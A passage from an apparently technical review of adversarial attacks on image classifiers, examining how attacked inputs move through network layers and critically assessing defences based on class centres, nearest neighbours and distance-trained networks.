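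They conclude that a network can be robust without collapsing. Collapse also does not make a network robust, since PGD fools the ordinary networks every time even though their clean clusters are as tight as any. The neatness of a network's final-layer clusters is therefore a poor guide to its robustness.

### The 40% figure for early layers

Su and colleagues computed class centres after each block of layers, at five points in ResNet-18 and eight in VGG11. In the early layers of the ordinary networks, the nearest-centre label was right for about 40% of the PGD images on CIFAR-10, in both the training and the test set, while the softmax label was right for almost none.

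A layer's accuracy under attack depends on both its accuracy on clean images and the share of correct labels it keeps under attack. A layer that labels 42% of clean images correctly and keeps 95% of those labels scores about 40% under attack, mainly because it classifies poorly to begin with. A layer that labels 90% correctly and keeps 44% of those labels also scores about 40%, but because the attack does serious damage.

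Su and colleagues report the nearest-centre rule's early-layer accuracy only for attacked images, but their other measurements point towards the first case. In the early layers, attacked images were spread around their class averages as widely as clean images were, and Su and colleagues describe the two kinds of image as indistinguishable at that depth. If that were literally true, the rule's accuracy on clean images would also be about 40%. *Are All Layers Created Equal* (2025) describes how successive layers increasingly compress each class and separate it from the others, so classes are still poorly separated in the early layers and a low accuracy there would not be surprising.

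The inference does not necessarily hold, though, because Su and colleagues measured spread around the averages of the attacked images, while the nearest-centre accuracy uses clean centres. An attack that shifted a whole class uniformly would leave the spread unchanged but could still change many labels. Clean accuracy in those layers may well be somewhat above 40%.

On this reading, weak clean classification probably explains most of the 60% that the early layers get wrong, and the small displacement explains why they get anything right. The 40% they get right is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, but a system that relied on early centres for its label to achieve this would likely lose much of its clean accuracy. PGD also targeted only the softmax output, so it was not optimised to move the early representations.

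Su and colleagues note that these early layers scored higher under attack than those of an adversarially trained network, but warn that the scores are not directly comparable. A separate attack was computed against each network. An ordinary network's later layers magnify small changes, so PGD can succeed while barely changing the early layers' representations. Against an adversarially trained network, PGD probably has to change those representations more to have any effect.

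### Clean and attacked accuracy for the same layers

In *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) give figures for both clean and attacked inputs at the same layers, though in an easier setting. They used VGG16 on MNIST and gave each image the label of its nearest neighbour among 200 training examples per class. The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, or about 77/255.

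| Layer | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM, 0.3 | Under PGD, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.5% | 69.2% | not reported |
| 7 | 98.9% | 44.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 26.4% | 7.6% |
| 13 | 96.8% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| Softmax label | 99.5% | 19.9% | 3.9% |

Poor classification of clean inputs explains almost none of the errors here. At layer 4, the rule classifies 95.5% of clean digits correctly, and FGSM lowers that accuracy by 26 percentage points. At layer 7, roughly halfway through the network, FGSM lowers accuracy by 54 points and PGD by 80. Accuracy at early layers can therefore fall sharply even under an attack that does not target them.

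These figures cannot replace the missing clean accuracy for CIFAR-10, because MNIST digits are so simple that an early layer already separates them well, and the perturbation limit is nearly ten times as large as the one Su and colleagues used. In both studies, however, the cluster label gets worse under attack as the layers get deeper. By layer 13, the cluster label is only 3.4 points better than the softmax label under FGSM and 0.9 points better under PGD.

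### How the displacement grows with depth

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) measured how attacks shift a network's representation of an image. They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and attacked 50 images from each of eight classes, including taxis, zebras and bananas. Each attack aimed for a wrong class chosen in advance. At four depths, they computed the cosine similarity between the representations of the original and attacked images.

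The cosine similarity fell slowly at first and then faster and faster, in every network and for every attack. In the last measured layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it dropped to about 0.2 under PGD and the closely related basic iterative method (BIM). A cosine of 0.2 means an angle of 78 degrees. The largest possible angle between two ResNet representations at that point is 90 degrees, because the activations are never negative.

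A change of a few pixel steps starts small and grows somewhat at each layer, which helps explain why early layers resist softmax-only attacks. But cosine similarity to the original image does not show which class the attacked image is near, because a representation can stay inside a wide cluster after a large change in direction or cross into a neighbouring one after a small change.

Mikriukov and colleagues also broke the displacements in the deeper layers into a few main directions. Attacks aimed at the same class shared similar directions even when they started from very different pictures. In ResNet-50, for example, the attacks that made the network classify vehicles, animals and fruit as taxis formed two large groups with similar directions. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that attacked images line up with the centre of the class they are mistaken for.

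### Attacked inputs that stay near their own class

Pócoš and colleagues found that some of their attacked images still had mostly neighbours of the correct class in the last hidden layer, although the softmax label was wrong. This seems to contradict the findings above.

They trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional one on MNIST, and a deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 87.2%. They generated about 12,000 adversarial inputs for each network with four kinds of attack. PGD used $\ell_\infty$ limits of 0.01 to 0.15 on MNIST and 0.01 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. A Carlini-Wagner attack minimized the Euclidean length of the change, and a variant minimized the sum of pixel changes. The fourth attack altered up to 50 pixels, one at a time, until the label changed.

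For each attacked image, the nearest neighbours were found at every layer among the training examples of the true class and the wrongly predicted class. The share of these neighbours from the true class was high in the first layers for all attacks. Under PGD, it fell almost to zero within several layers in the fully connected network and the CIFAR-10 network, but only at the very end in the convolutional MNIST network. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack and its variant, the true class often still had the majority near the last hidden layer. Under the single-pixel attack, the wrong class had a narrow majority at the end.

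Distances at different layers are hard to compare because the layers have different numbers of coordinates, so Pócoš and colleagues devised a second test that works in pixel space. At a given layer, they approximated the attacked image's representation as closely as possible with a weighted mix of nearby training representations. They then blended the corresponding training images using the same weights and measured the blend's distance from images of the true class and of the predicted class. Across successive layers, the blends moved away from the true class and towards the predicted one, most strongly under PGD. This shift was gradual in the fully connected network and occurred mostly in the last few hidden layers of the other two networks.

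Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, found an even sharper contrast. They attacked the 9,276 CIFAR-10 test images that their 18-layer network labelled correctly. They compressed the last hidden layer's 512 coordinates to two with UMAP, a mapping method that tries to keep neighbours together, and looked up each attacked image's nearest clean image on the map. The clean image's class matched the attacked image's new softmax label for 99.5% of the BIM images and 86% of the FGSM images, both at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 3/255. The match rate was only 35% for the Carlini-Wagner images, although that attack had fooled the network every time. Attacked aeroplanes, for example, sat just outside the aeroplane cluster.

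These Carlini-Wagner images behave like the attack in the worked example that stopped inside the wedge between the two boundaries. Steinberg and Munro left the images unrounded because the changes were so slight that rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file mostly undid the attack.

### Attack, distance measure or network

The type of attack accounts for most of the disagreement. Pócoš and colleagues, and Steinberg and Munro, each changed the attack while keeping the network and the measure fixed, and the share of neighbours in the wrong class went from almost all to a minority.

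Attack strength is part of the reason, but which attack is stronger depends on the measure. In experiments by Pócoš and colleagues on CIFAR-10, PGD changed an image by an average Euclidean length of 1.46, and the Carlini-Wagner attack by 0.21. The order was reversed for the largest change to any one pixel value, which was 0.03 for PGD and 0.04 for Carlini-Wagner. When each attack stops is probably the better explanation, because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, until it runs out of steps.

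Mikriukov and colleagues took the displacement that an attack had caused in a deep layer and gradually added it to the clean representation. With the full PGD displacement, the network gave the target class a probability near 1. The probability was clearly lower with the full Carlini-Wagner displacement, but it rose when they moved further in the same direction. The main directions of the two attacks were also similar. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore also seems to move images toward the wrong cluster, but not as far. Su and colleagues likewise found that PGD disturbed the clusters less at perturbation limits of 2/255 and 4/255 than at 8/255.

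The percentages depend heavily on how distance is measured. When Steinberg and Munro replaced UMAP with principal components analysis, a linear projection, the share for BIM fell from 99.5% to 41% on the same representations. Their percentages therefore reflect the two-dimensional projection at least as much as the layer itself. The contrast between attacks depends less on the projection, since Carlini-Wagner had the lowest share under all seven projections they tried.

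The two MNIST networks of Pócoš and colleagues suggest that the choice of network mainly affects how many layers an attacked image passes through before it moves closer to another class, but the effect may be larger. Those networks were small and not trained to collapse. Su and colleagues trained theirs until the clean clusters were as tight as they could get, but attacked them only with PGD. None of these studies measured nearest-centre labels for a Carlini-Wagner attack on a collapsed network. Under exact collapse, the wedge where the cluster and softmax labels differ disappears, so the cluster label could not correct the error even if the image had not moved far from its own class.

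### Clean inputs in the wrong cluster

Unaltered images can also get two different labels. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, looked for such cases in the softmax outputs. They treated the output for each digit, a list of ten probabilities, as a point in ten-dimensional space. They averaged the outputs of the correctly classified MNIST training digits to get one centre per class and used these as the starting centres for k-means.

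Of about 59,000 correctly classified digits, all but two were in the cluster of their own class. One of the two was a 6. The network gave it a probability of 0.495 of being a 6 and 0.491 of being a 5, so its softmax label was 6. But it was slightly closer to the centre of the 5s (0.696) than to the centre of the 6s (0.697), so its cluster label was 5.

This can happen because the centres are not exactly at the corners where one class has probability 1. Suppose the average correct 5 had a probability of 0.98 for its class and the average correct 6 had 0.99. The centre of the 5s would then be slightly nearer to the middle of the space, which would be enough to outweigh a 0.004 lead in probability for the 6.

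Two disagreements in 59,000 is close to the best case for agreement between the labels, since the softmax label is given by the largest entry of the point that k-means clusters. Labels from hidden layers disagree with the softmax label more often. Asadi and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 99.5% for the softmax label and 95.5% for the nearest-neighbour label at layer 4. If both figures refer to the same digits, the two labels differ on at least 4% of them, and a detector that flagged every disagreement would have a false alarm rate of at least 4% on clean digits.

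Sikar and colleagues use the distances to decide when a system should answer "unknown". On MNIST, reducing the allowed distance from 0.8 to 0.05 raised the ratio of correct to incorrect answers from 64:1 to 632:1, but also discarded about 8% of the correct answers. They also converted CIFAR-10 photographs into the format of MNIST digits and fed them to the same network. The 0.05 limit rejected 97% of them, but 3% were as close to a digit's centre as a typical real digit is.

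The study includes no adversarial inputs, and the geometry suggests that these clusters would do little to detect them. An attack that raises a wrong class to a probability of 0.99 puts the output within 0.015 of that class's corner, and so close to the centre of its cluster. A distance limit can catch an attack that leaves the network undecided, as it was with the 6 that was nearly a 5, but it can't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer.

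## Experiments that relabel attacked inputs from hidden layers

A softmax-only attack often leaves an image close to its own class in the earlier layers, so a label read from those layers can be right when the softmax label is wrong. Studies from 2018 and 2025 built working classifiers on this idea. Both use an ordinarily trained network and change only how the label is read.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

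For their 2018 method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, Papernot and McDaniel ran every training image through the network and stored its representation at each layer. The method then processes a new image in four steps.

1. At each layer, the method finds the 75 training images whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to the new one. The first layers can have tens of thousands of activations, so the search uses locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar vectors into the same bins and compares only those.

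2. For each class $c$, it counts the neighbours that have a different label, over all layers together. This count is the nonconformity of the class:
$$\alpha(x,c)=\sum_{l}\#\{\text{neighbours at layer } l \text{ with a label other than } c\}.$$

3. It compares the count with those of labelled images that played no part in training. For each of these held-out images, the method has already computed the nonconformity of the true label. The score of class $c$ is the share of held-out images that fit their own class no better than the new image fits $c$:
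$$q_c(x)=\frac{\#\{\text{held-out images with nonconformity}\ \ge\ \alpha(x,c)\}}{\#\{\text{held-out images}\}}.$$

4. The class with the highest $q_c$ becomes the label. The highest $q_c$ is also the label's credibility, and one minus the second-highest is its confidence.

Suppose a network has four layers, and an attack has made softmax label a handwritten 7 as a 2. Of the image's 300 neighbours, 140 are 7s, mostly from the first two layers, 130 are 2s, mostly from the last two, and 30 are other digits. The nonconformity is then 160 for class 7 and 170 for class 2. If 6 of 750 held-out images have a nonconformity of at least 160, and 3 have at least 170, class 7 scores 0.008 and class 2 scores 0.004. The method correctly labels the image a 7, with a confidence of 0.996 and a credibility of 0.008. The confidence is high because class 2 fits badly, but the low credibility shows that class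 7 also fits badly.

Since $q_c$ never increases as $\alpha$ increases, the label is the most common class among all the neighbours. The held-out images affect only the confidence and credibility, except when several classes tie. Ties could occur if every class fits worse than all the held-out images, because every score is then zero. Papernot and McDaniel report that ties were rare.

### Accuracy on digits, house numbers and traffic signs

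Papernot and McDaniel tested the method with convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes). They held out 750 or 850 images in each test set from the evaluation. They used softmax-only attacks, namely FGSM and BIM, which had an $\ell_\infty$ limit, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimised the $\ell_2$ change.

| Dataset | Attack | Softmax label | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
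|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| MNIST | FGSM, 0.25 (64/255) | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM, 0.25 (64/255) | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | none | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| SVHN | FGSM, 0.05 (13/255) | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM, 0.05 (13/255) | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | none | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| GTSRB | FGSM, 0.1 (26/255) | 12.3% | 22.3% |
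| GTSRB | BIM, 0.1 (26/255) | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The method barely lowers accuracy on clean images, and it recovers most of the accuracy lost to the Carlini-Wagner attack. But that attack ran with its margin parameter at zero, so it could stop just past the softmax boundary, where the image still had many neighbours from its own class. An attacker could instead use BIM, which pushes images further past the boundary and leaves the method with 14% to 18% accuracy.

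Pooling all the layers probably contributes to the low BIM figures. Each layer supplies 75 neighbours, so the late layers, where the attack has moved the input's representation towards the wrong class, count as much as the early ones.

Papernot and McDaniel emphasize credibility more than the label. Most attacked images had a credibility below 0.5, whereas softmax often gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. Credibility also makes the false alarm rate easy to control. If new clean images come from the same source as the held-out ones, the true class scores below 0.05 for at most about 5% of them, and an image's credibility is never lower than its true class's score. A credibility threshold of 0.05 therefore rejects at most about 5% of clean images. A threshold of 0.5 catches more attacks but could reject up to half the clean images.

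The main results plot accuracy against credibility and don't show how many attacks a given credibility threshold would catch. Inputs that haven't been attacked can also have low credibility. MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees had an average credibility of 9%.

The original study included an attack on the hidden layers. For each image, Papernot and McDaniel chose as a guide the image from another class with the closest first-layer representation, then altered the original until its first-layer representation resembled the guide's. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with changes limited to 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with changes limited to 0.1. They note that many of the successful images had become ambiguous to people or now showed the wrong digit. This is a reasonable objection to such large limits, but it doesn't show that smaller changes would fail. The attack imitated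 a single guide at a single layer, and researchers have since built stronger attacks on the neighbour search.

### Sun and colleagues' layer paths

Sun and colleagues replaced the neighbours with class centres and dropped the late layers from the vote. They drew on two earlier ideas. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) treated an image's passage through the layers as a movement and used features of that movement to detect attacks. In *Progressive Feedforward Collapse of ResNet Training*, Wang, Gai and Zhang (2024) conjectured that representations in a well-trained residual network come closer to neural collapse with every block. Their measures of collapse improved steadily with depth on several datasets.

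Sun and colleagues call the sequence of representations that an image produces, block by block, its feature path. Each class also has a path, made of its centres. They expected a clean image to follow its class's path closely, and an attacked image to start near its own class and end near another, so that it matches no single path well.

The detector combines each class's cosine similarities from all blocks except the final ones. In the final blocks, the clusters have collapsed and similarities are high for almost every image. Attacked images would look normal there because they tend to align with a wrong class centre. The system flags an image if its highest class score is below 0.6855.

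Blocks 2, 3 and 4 then vote on the label of each flagged image, and each block votes for the class with the most similar centre. The other images keep their softmax label. All three blocks are in the first half of their network, since ResNet-20 has nine residual blocks in this version and ResNet-18 has eight.

Class centres take up far less memory than stored neighbours. Ten centres at each of ResNet-20's nine blocks come to about 740,000 numbers, while Deep k-Nearest Neighbors would have to store about 3.7 billion for the same blocks and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Using the centres adds only a handful of similarity calculations per image, so Sun and colleagues are right that their method takes little computation compared with adversarial training.

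The experiment used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and attacked versions of them. The attack was 20 steps of Auto-PGD against the softmax output, with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Softmax, ordinary training | 92.03% | 4.91% |
| ResNet-20 | Layer paths | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-20 | Softmax, adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% |
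| ResNet-18 | Softmax, ordinary training | 92.24% | 4.90% |
| ResNet-18 | Layer paths | 80.01% | 46.10% |
| ResNet-18 | Softmax, adversarial training | 78.48% | 50.74% |

The layer paths recover about 40 percentage points of adversarial accuracy on both networks, but clean accuracy falls by 9 points on ResNet-20 and 12 on ResNet-18. Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-20 to show progressive collapse and ResNet-18 in the standard way. ResNet-18 did slightly better under attack, so they conclude that the method does not depend on tight clusters. Because the two networks also differ in architecture, the comparison is weak evidence about what collapse contributes, but it does show that the method can work without special training.

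The detection rate was 82.8% on ResNet-18 and 80.28% on ResNet-20. The drop in clean accuracy implies a false alarm rate of at least 12.2% on ResNet-18 and 9.3% on ResNet-20. The true rates are probably much higher, since the vote must label some of the wrongly flagged images correctly. If softmax would have labelled 90% of those images correctly and the vote labels 50% correctly, the false alarm rates are about 31% on ResNet-18 and 23% on ResNet-20.

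### Overall accuracy as attacks become more common

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many inputs are attacked. If a share $p$ of the images has been through this attack, the overall accuracy of a method is

$$(1-p)\times\text{clean accuracy}+p\times\text{adversarial accuracy}.$$

The table applies this formula to the figures above. The two softmax columns for each network refer to ordinary and adversarial training.

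| Share attacked | ResNet-20, ordinary | ResNet-20, layer paths | ResNet-20, adversarial | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, layer paths | ResNet-18, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | 82.8% | 77.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 83.3% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 83.5% | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| 25% | 70.3% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 70.4% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 65.3% | 48.6% | 63.1% | 64.6% |
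| 100% | 4.9% | 44.2% | 52.9% | 4.9% | 46.1% | 50.7% |

On ResNet-20, the ordinary softmax label is the best choice until about 19% of the images are attacked. Layer paths are best from there to 37%, and adversarial training is best above that. The advantage of layer paths peaks at only 1.9 percentage points, when 23% of the images are attacked.

On ResNet-18, the layer paths lead only between 22.9% and 24.8%, by at most 0.1 points. This lead is well within sampling error, since an accuracy of 46% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point.

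A system that is rarely attacked would lose accuracy by switching from softmax to layer paths. If one image in a thousand were attacked, ResNet-20 would label 82.7% of images correctly with layer paths, compared with 91.9% with softmax. These figures weight all errors equally, but an operator may care far more about errors on attacked images. That operator would have more reason to choose adversarial training, which has the highest adversarial accuracy on both networks.

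### Problems in the experimental design

Sun and colleagues don't make clear which images the 44.17% covers. They write that they used "the post-detection results as the dataset for the recognition task", which could mean that they computed it over the flagged attacks only. The system misses about a fifth of the attacks on ResNet-20, and those images keep their softmax labels, which are nearly always wrong. If the 44.17% covers only flagged attacks, the whole system would label between 35.5% and 40.4% of attacked images correctly. The range in which layer paths lead would then shrink to at most 21–29% on ResNet-20 and disappear on ResNet-18.

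The attacked images also influenced the settings. Sun and colleagues set the threshold with a version of Otsu's method, which splits a mixed set of values into two groups that are as distinct as possible, here the similarities of clean and attacked images. They also chose blocks 2, 3 and 4 because these labelled attacked images best. This seems to conflict with their statement that the method uses no prior information about attacks.

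They mention no validation set and generated the attacked images from the test set, so they seem to have used the same images to set the threshold, pick the blocks and compute the final scores. Papernot and McDaniel, by contrast, removed their held-out images from the evaluation.

This probably inflates the results by less than a percentage point, because one threshold and a choice between a few combinations of blocks leave little room for overfitting to 10,000 images. The ResNet-18 experiments also reused the same three blocks without a new selection, which gives a partial check. A greater concern is that the threshold and the choice of blocks are both tuned to one attack at one size. A Carlini-Wagner attack, or PGD at 2/255, might leave an image's similarity above the threshold, and the system would then keep the wrong softmax label.

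ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 have the same threshold to four decimal places. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that small differences in architecture have little effect on the feature paths. But two separately fitted thresholds would be unlikely to match exactly, and the researchers may have just reused the ResNet-20 threshold for ResNet-18. If so, that would be evidence in favor of the method, because the threshold worked on a network it wasn't fitted to.

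The voting results do not fit the voting rule as described. The last block in the vote is supposed to break ties, so with two equally weighted blocks the later one always decides, because the two either agree or tie. Blocks 2 and 4 should therefore have exactly the same accuracy as blocks 3 and 4, but the reported figures are 36.26% and 43% on ResNet-20, and 38.47% and 45.12% on ResNet-18. Giving ties to the earlier block doesn't explain the figures either, because then blocks 2 and 3 would have to match blocks 2 and 4, and they score 37.16% and 36.26% on ResNet-20. Perhaps the code breaks ties by class number, as a simple search for the maximum would. The 44.17% figure may still be correct, but someone trying to reproduce it would have to guess the tie-breaking rule.

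The attack may have been weak even against softmax. In this experiment, 20 steps of Auto-PGD left about 5% accuracy, whereas Su and colleagues reduced their ordinarily trained networks to zero accuracy with ten steps of PGD at the same perturbation limit. This comparison is only weak evidence because the networks differ.

The most serious problem is that the attack targets only the softmax classifier. It tried directly to lower the 52.94% accuracy of adversarial training, but not the 44.17% accuracy of layer paths. An adaptive attack wouldn't have to lower the layer-path accuracy much further to change the comparison. If it fell below 35.8% on ResNet-20, layer paths would no longer lead at any share of attacked images. On ResNet-18 the threshold is 45.6%, only half a percentage point below the reported result.

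### The claim of inherent robustness

Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have an "inherent adversarial robustness" that researchers have overlooked. Their figures support only the narrower claim that, when an attack targets the final scores, the early blocks still contain enough information to label a good part of the attacked images correctly. The 40% early-layer accuracy measured by Su and colleagues also suggests this.

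The best evidence for this comes from a much deeper network, a ResNet-152 that Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They trained a separate linear classifier on the representations at each layer, then attacked the network's final label on 128 images at 8/255. The classifiers' accuracy fell only slightly except in the last few layers, and the probability of the attacker's target class rose only in those layers. A trained linear classifier can use directions that a comparison with class averages ignores, so the layers may retain more information about the true class than the nearest-centre label shows.

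Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *FACM*, had already used classifiers on hidden layers to correct the softmax label, and they offer a proof that attacks affect hidden layers less than the last one. The proof concerns the region of inputs that receive a given sequence of labels from the first few classifiers. Also requiring a particular label from the next classifier can only shrink this region, so an attacked image that has just left the smaller region may still lie in the larger one and keep its early labels. The proof shows that early labels can survive a small change, but not how often they do, and it assumes that the attack moves the image no further than necessary.

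Attacks also change the representations in early layers. Papernot and McDaniel found that, in the lower layers, the neighbours of attacked traffic signs came from more classes than those of clean signs. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained different parts of VGG and ResNet networks on adversarial inputs. Retraining only the later layers did not make the networks robust, and Siddiqui and Breuel attribute the weakness to the early layers that extract simple features. These findings are compatible with high early-layer accuracy, because an attack can change an early representation enough to cause errors in later layers while leaving the image closer to its own class than to any other.

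In a second experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked hidden layers directly. They chose five layers spread through the same network and attacked the linear classifier at each one, using 512 images and the same limit of 8/255. Accuracy at the targeted layer fell to zero every time. Attacks on early layers mostly left the middle and late ones unaffected, and attacks on late layers mostly left the early ones unaffected. Early labels therefore survive an ordinary attack because it targets the output, and the layers that produce them are no harder to attack than the output.

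This separation between layers would help a system that required many layers to agree, but it barely helps the layer paths. Once the system of Sun and colleagues flags an image, it ignores the softmax label. The attacker only has to make blocks 2, 3 and 4 vote for a wrong class while keeping the best similarity under the threshold. The three blocks are adjacent, so a change that makes one vote for the wrong class will probably affect the others too.

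Even combining layers from the whole depth of a network has not been enough to stop adaptive attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a system that does this and also views each image at several resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used an adaptive attack to lower its adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 62% to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

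## Experiments with networks trained to classify by distance

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and the layer paths take a cluster label from a network trained to produce softmax scores. A designer can instead train the network to output an image's distance to each class centre. This training directly rewards placing each image near the right centre, which should suit the cluster rule better. It also makes the experiments harder to interpret, because such a network differs from an ordinary one in both its representations and its classification rule.

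### How the training changes

A distance network has class centres in place of the final layer's weights and biases. The designer can fix the centres in advance, let training adjust them like any other parameter, or keep replacing them with the current class means.

The idea is older than modern deep learning. LeNet5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s, compared its last representation with a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s for each character and chose the nearest pattern. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, recount how softmax displaced this design, partly because it trained well without special tricks. They revived distance outputs with the loss

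$$d_y+\sum_{c\ne y}\max(0,\ \lambda-d_c),$$

where $d_c$ is the distance to class $c$ and $y$ is the true class. The first term pulls a representation towards its own centre. The second pushes it away from every other centre that is closer than $\lambda$. Without that push, a network with movable centres could reduce the loss to zero by sending every image and every centre to the same point. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also reject any input that is too far from all the centres. They tested the method only on MNIST.

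### Max-Mahalanobis networks

Another way to stop the centres from merging is to fix them far apart. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, gave all $C$ centres the same length $r$ and spaced them evenly:

$$\mu_c\cdot\mu_{c'}=-\frac{r^2}{C-1}\qquad(c\ne c').$$

Two years later, Papyan and colleagues found that ordinary networks approach this arrangement late in training. A short program can compute the centres one coordinate at a time if the representation has at least $C-1$ coordinates.

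The justification depends on the assumption that each class forms a round Gaussian cluster of fixed width. The average example's distance from the boundary between two classes is then about half the distance between their centres, so the best centres are as far apart as their length allows. This argument concerns changes to the representation, but an attacker changes pixels, and the layers below could magnify a pixel change as much as they spread the centres. Pang and colleagues themselves expect very long centres to increase the network's weights.

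The 2018 network's training loss is the usual cross-entropy, with softmax applied to $-\tfrac12\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2$. Since all the centres $\mu_c$ have the same length, this is equivalent to an ordinary softmax layer with frozen weights $\mu_c$ and no biases. Experiments with this network therefore test the effect of frozen, evenly spaced weights more than the effect of classifying by distance.

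With $r=10$ and a ResNet-32, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.96%, against 92.87% for the softmax network. The results under attack looked extraordinary:

| CIFAR-10 attack | Size ($\ell_\infty$) | Softmax | Max-Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.04 (10/255) | 20.0% | 91.3% |
| BIM | 0.04 (10/255) | 5.5% | 91.2% |
| BIM, targeted | 0.04 (10/255) | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| FGSM | 0.20 (51/255) | 10.7% | 89.5% |
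| BIM | 0.20 (51/255) | 4.2% | 89.7% |
| BIM, targeted | 0.20 (51/255) | 0.6% | 31.2% |

These numbers are not credible. An attacker who can change every pixel value by 51 steps should lower the network's accuracy by more than two points. The targeted attack, which aims for the least likely class, also did far more damage than the untargeted one, when it should have done less because an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In the same paper, a Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the network on nearly every image with an average change of only 2.80 pixel steps (root mean square).

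Rounding may explain many of the failed untargeted attacks. At a class centre, the exponent for each wrong class is about −111, so its probability is around $10^{-48}$. Single-precision arithmetic cannot store a number that small, so the gradient of the untargeted loss rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. The targeted loss keeps a large gradient because the target class starts with almost no probability and the attack aims to raise it. Images further from their centre would have less extreme probabilities, so rounding may not explain every failed attack.

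*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from the same group, confirms that the first attacks were weak. Ten steps of targeted PGD at 8/255 reduced the earlier design's accuracy to at most 1%. Its advantage over a softmax network against the Carlini-Wagner attack also shrank. The attack needed a change 4.2 times as large as for the softmax network in 2018, but only 1.4 times as large in 2019.

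### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

The 2019 paper kept the fixed centres and dropped softmax from training. Its Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\lVert h-\mu_y\rVert^2 .$$

The gradient of the 2018 loss with respect to the representation $h$ is $\sum_c p_c\mu_c-\mu_y$, which approaches zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1, even if $h$ is far from its centre. The gradient of the centre loss is $h-\mu_y$, which is zero only at the centre. Training with the centre loss therefore keeps tightening a cluster after all its members are classified correctly.

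Pang and colleagues reasoned that robust learning needs many examples, and that packing the representations of existing examples densely could substitute for collecting more. But dense representations do not guarantee anything about nearby images. Su and colleagues' ordinary networks had very tight clusters, and PGD attacks succeeded against them every time.

The next table gives results for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. For the centre loss, an adaptive attack increased the distance from the true class's centre or, in its targeted form, reduced the distance to a wrong class's centre.

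| Training | Clean | Untargeted PGD | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9% | 3.6% | ≤1% |
| Max-Mahalanobis, 2018 | 92.4% | 9.7% | ≤1% |
| Centre loss, random centres | 92.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Centre loss, even centres | 92.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Adversarial training, softmax | 80.9% | 53.9% | 69.4% |
| Adversarial training, centre loss | 81.8% | 55.0% | 70.1% |

The centre loss barely lowers accuracy on clean images and raises it by 21 points under the untargeted attack. Most of that gain remains when the centres are placed randomly, so spacing the centres evenly is not the main cause. Combined with adversarial training, the loss adds about one point at this perturbation size.

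Pang and colleagues evaluated more carefully this time. They ran PGD for up to 200 steps and found no further drop in accuracy after 50. They also tried SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Accuracy under SPSA was 57% with 128 samples per step and 37% with 8,192, so using only a small sample would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

The attack objective was still flawed, because moving a representation away from its own centre changes the label only if another centre becomes nearer. At 16/255, the untargeted attack again left higher accuracy (17.5%) than the targeted one (13.4%), although it should be at least as strong because any wrong label counts as success. An attack on the difference between the two distances would avoid this problem. Tramèr and colleagues later substantially reduced the accuracy of thirteen defences, including the centre loss.

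### The cost on clean images

Even a robust distance-based classifier is of little use if it classifies ordinary images badly. *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports the best large-scale test of accuracy on ordinary images. Its method removes the final linear layer, groups each class's training representations into a few clusters, and gives an image the class of the nearest cluster centre.

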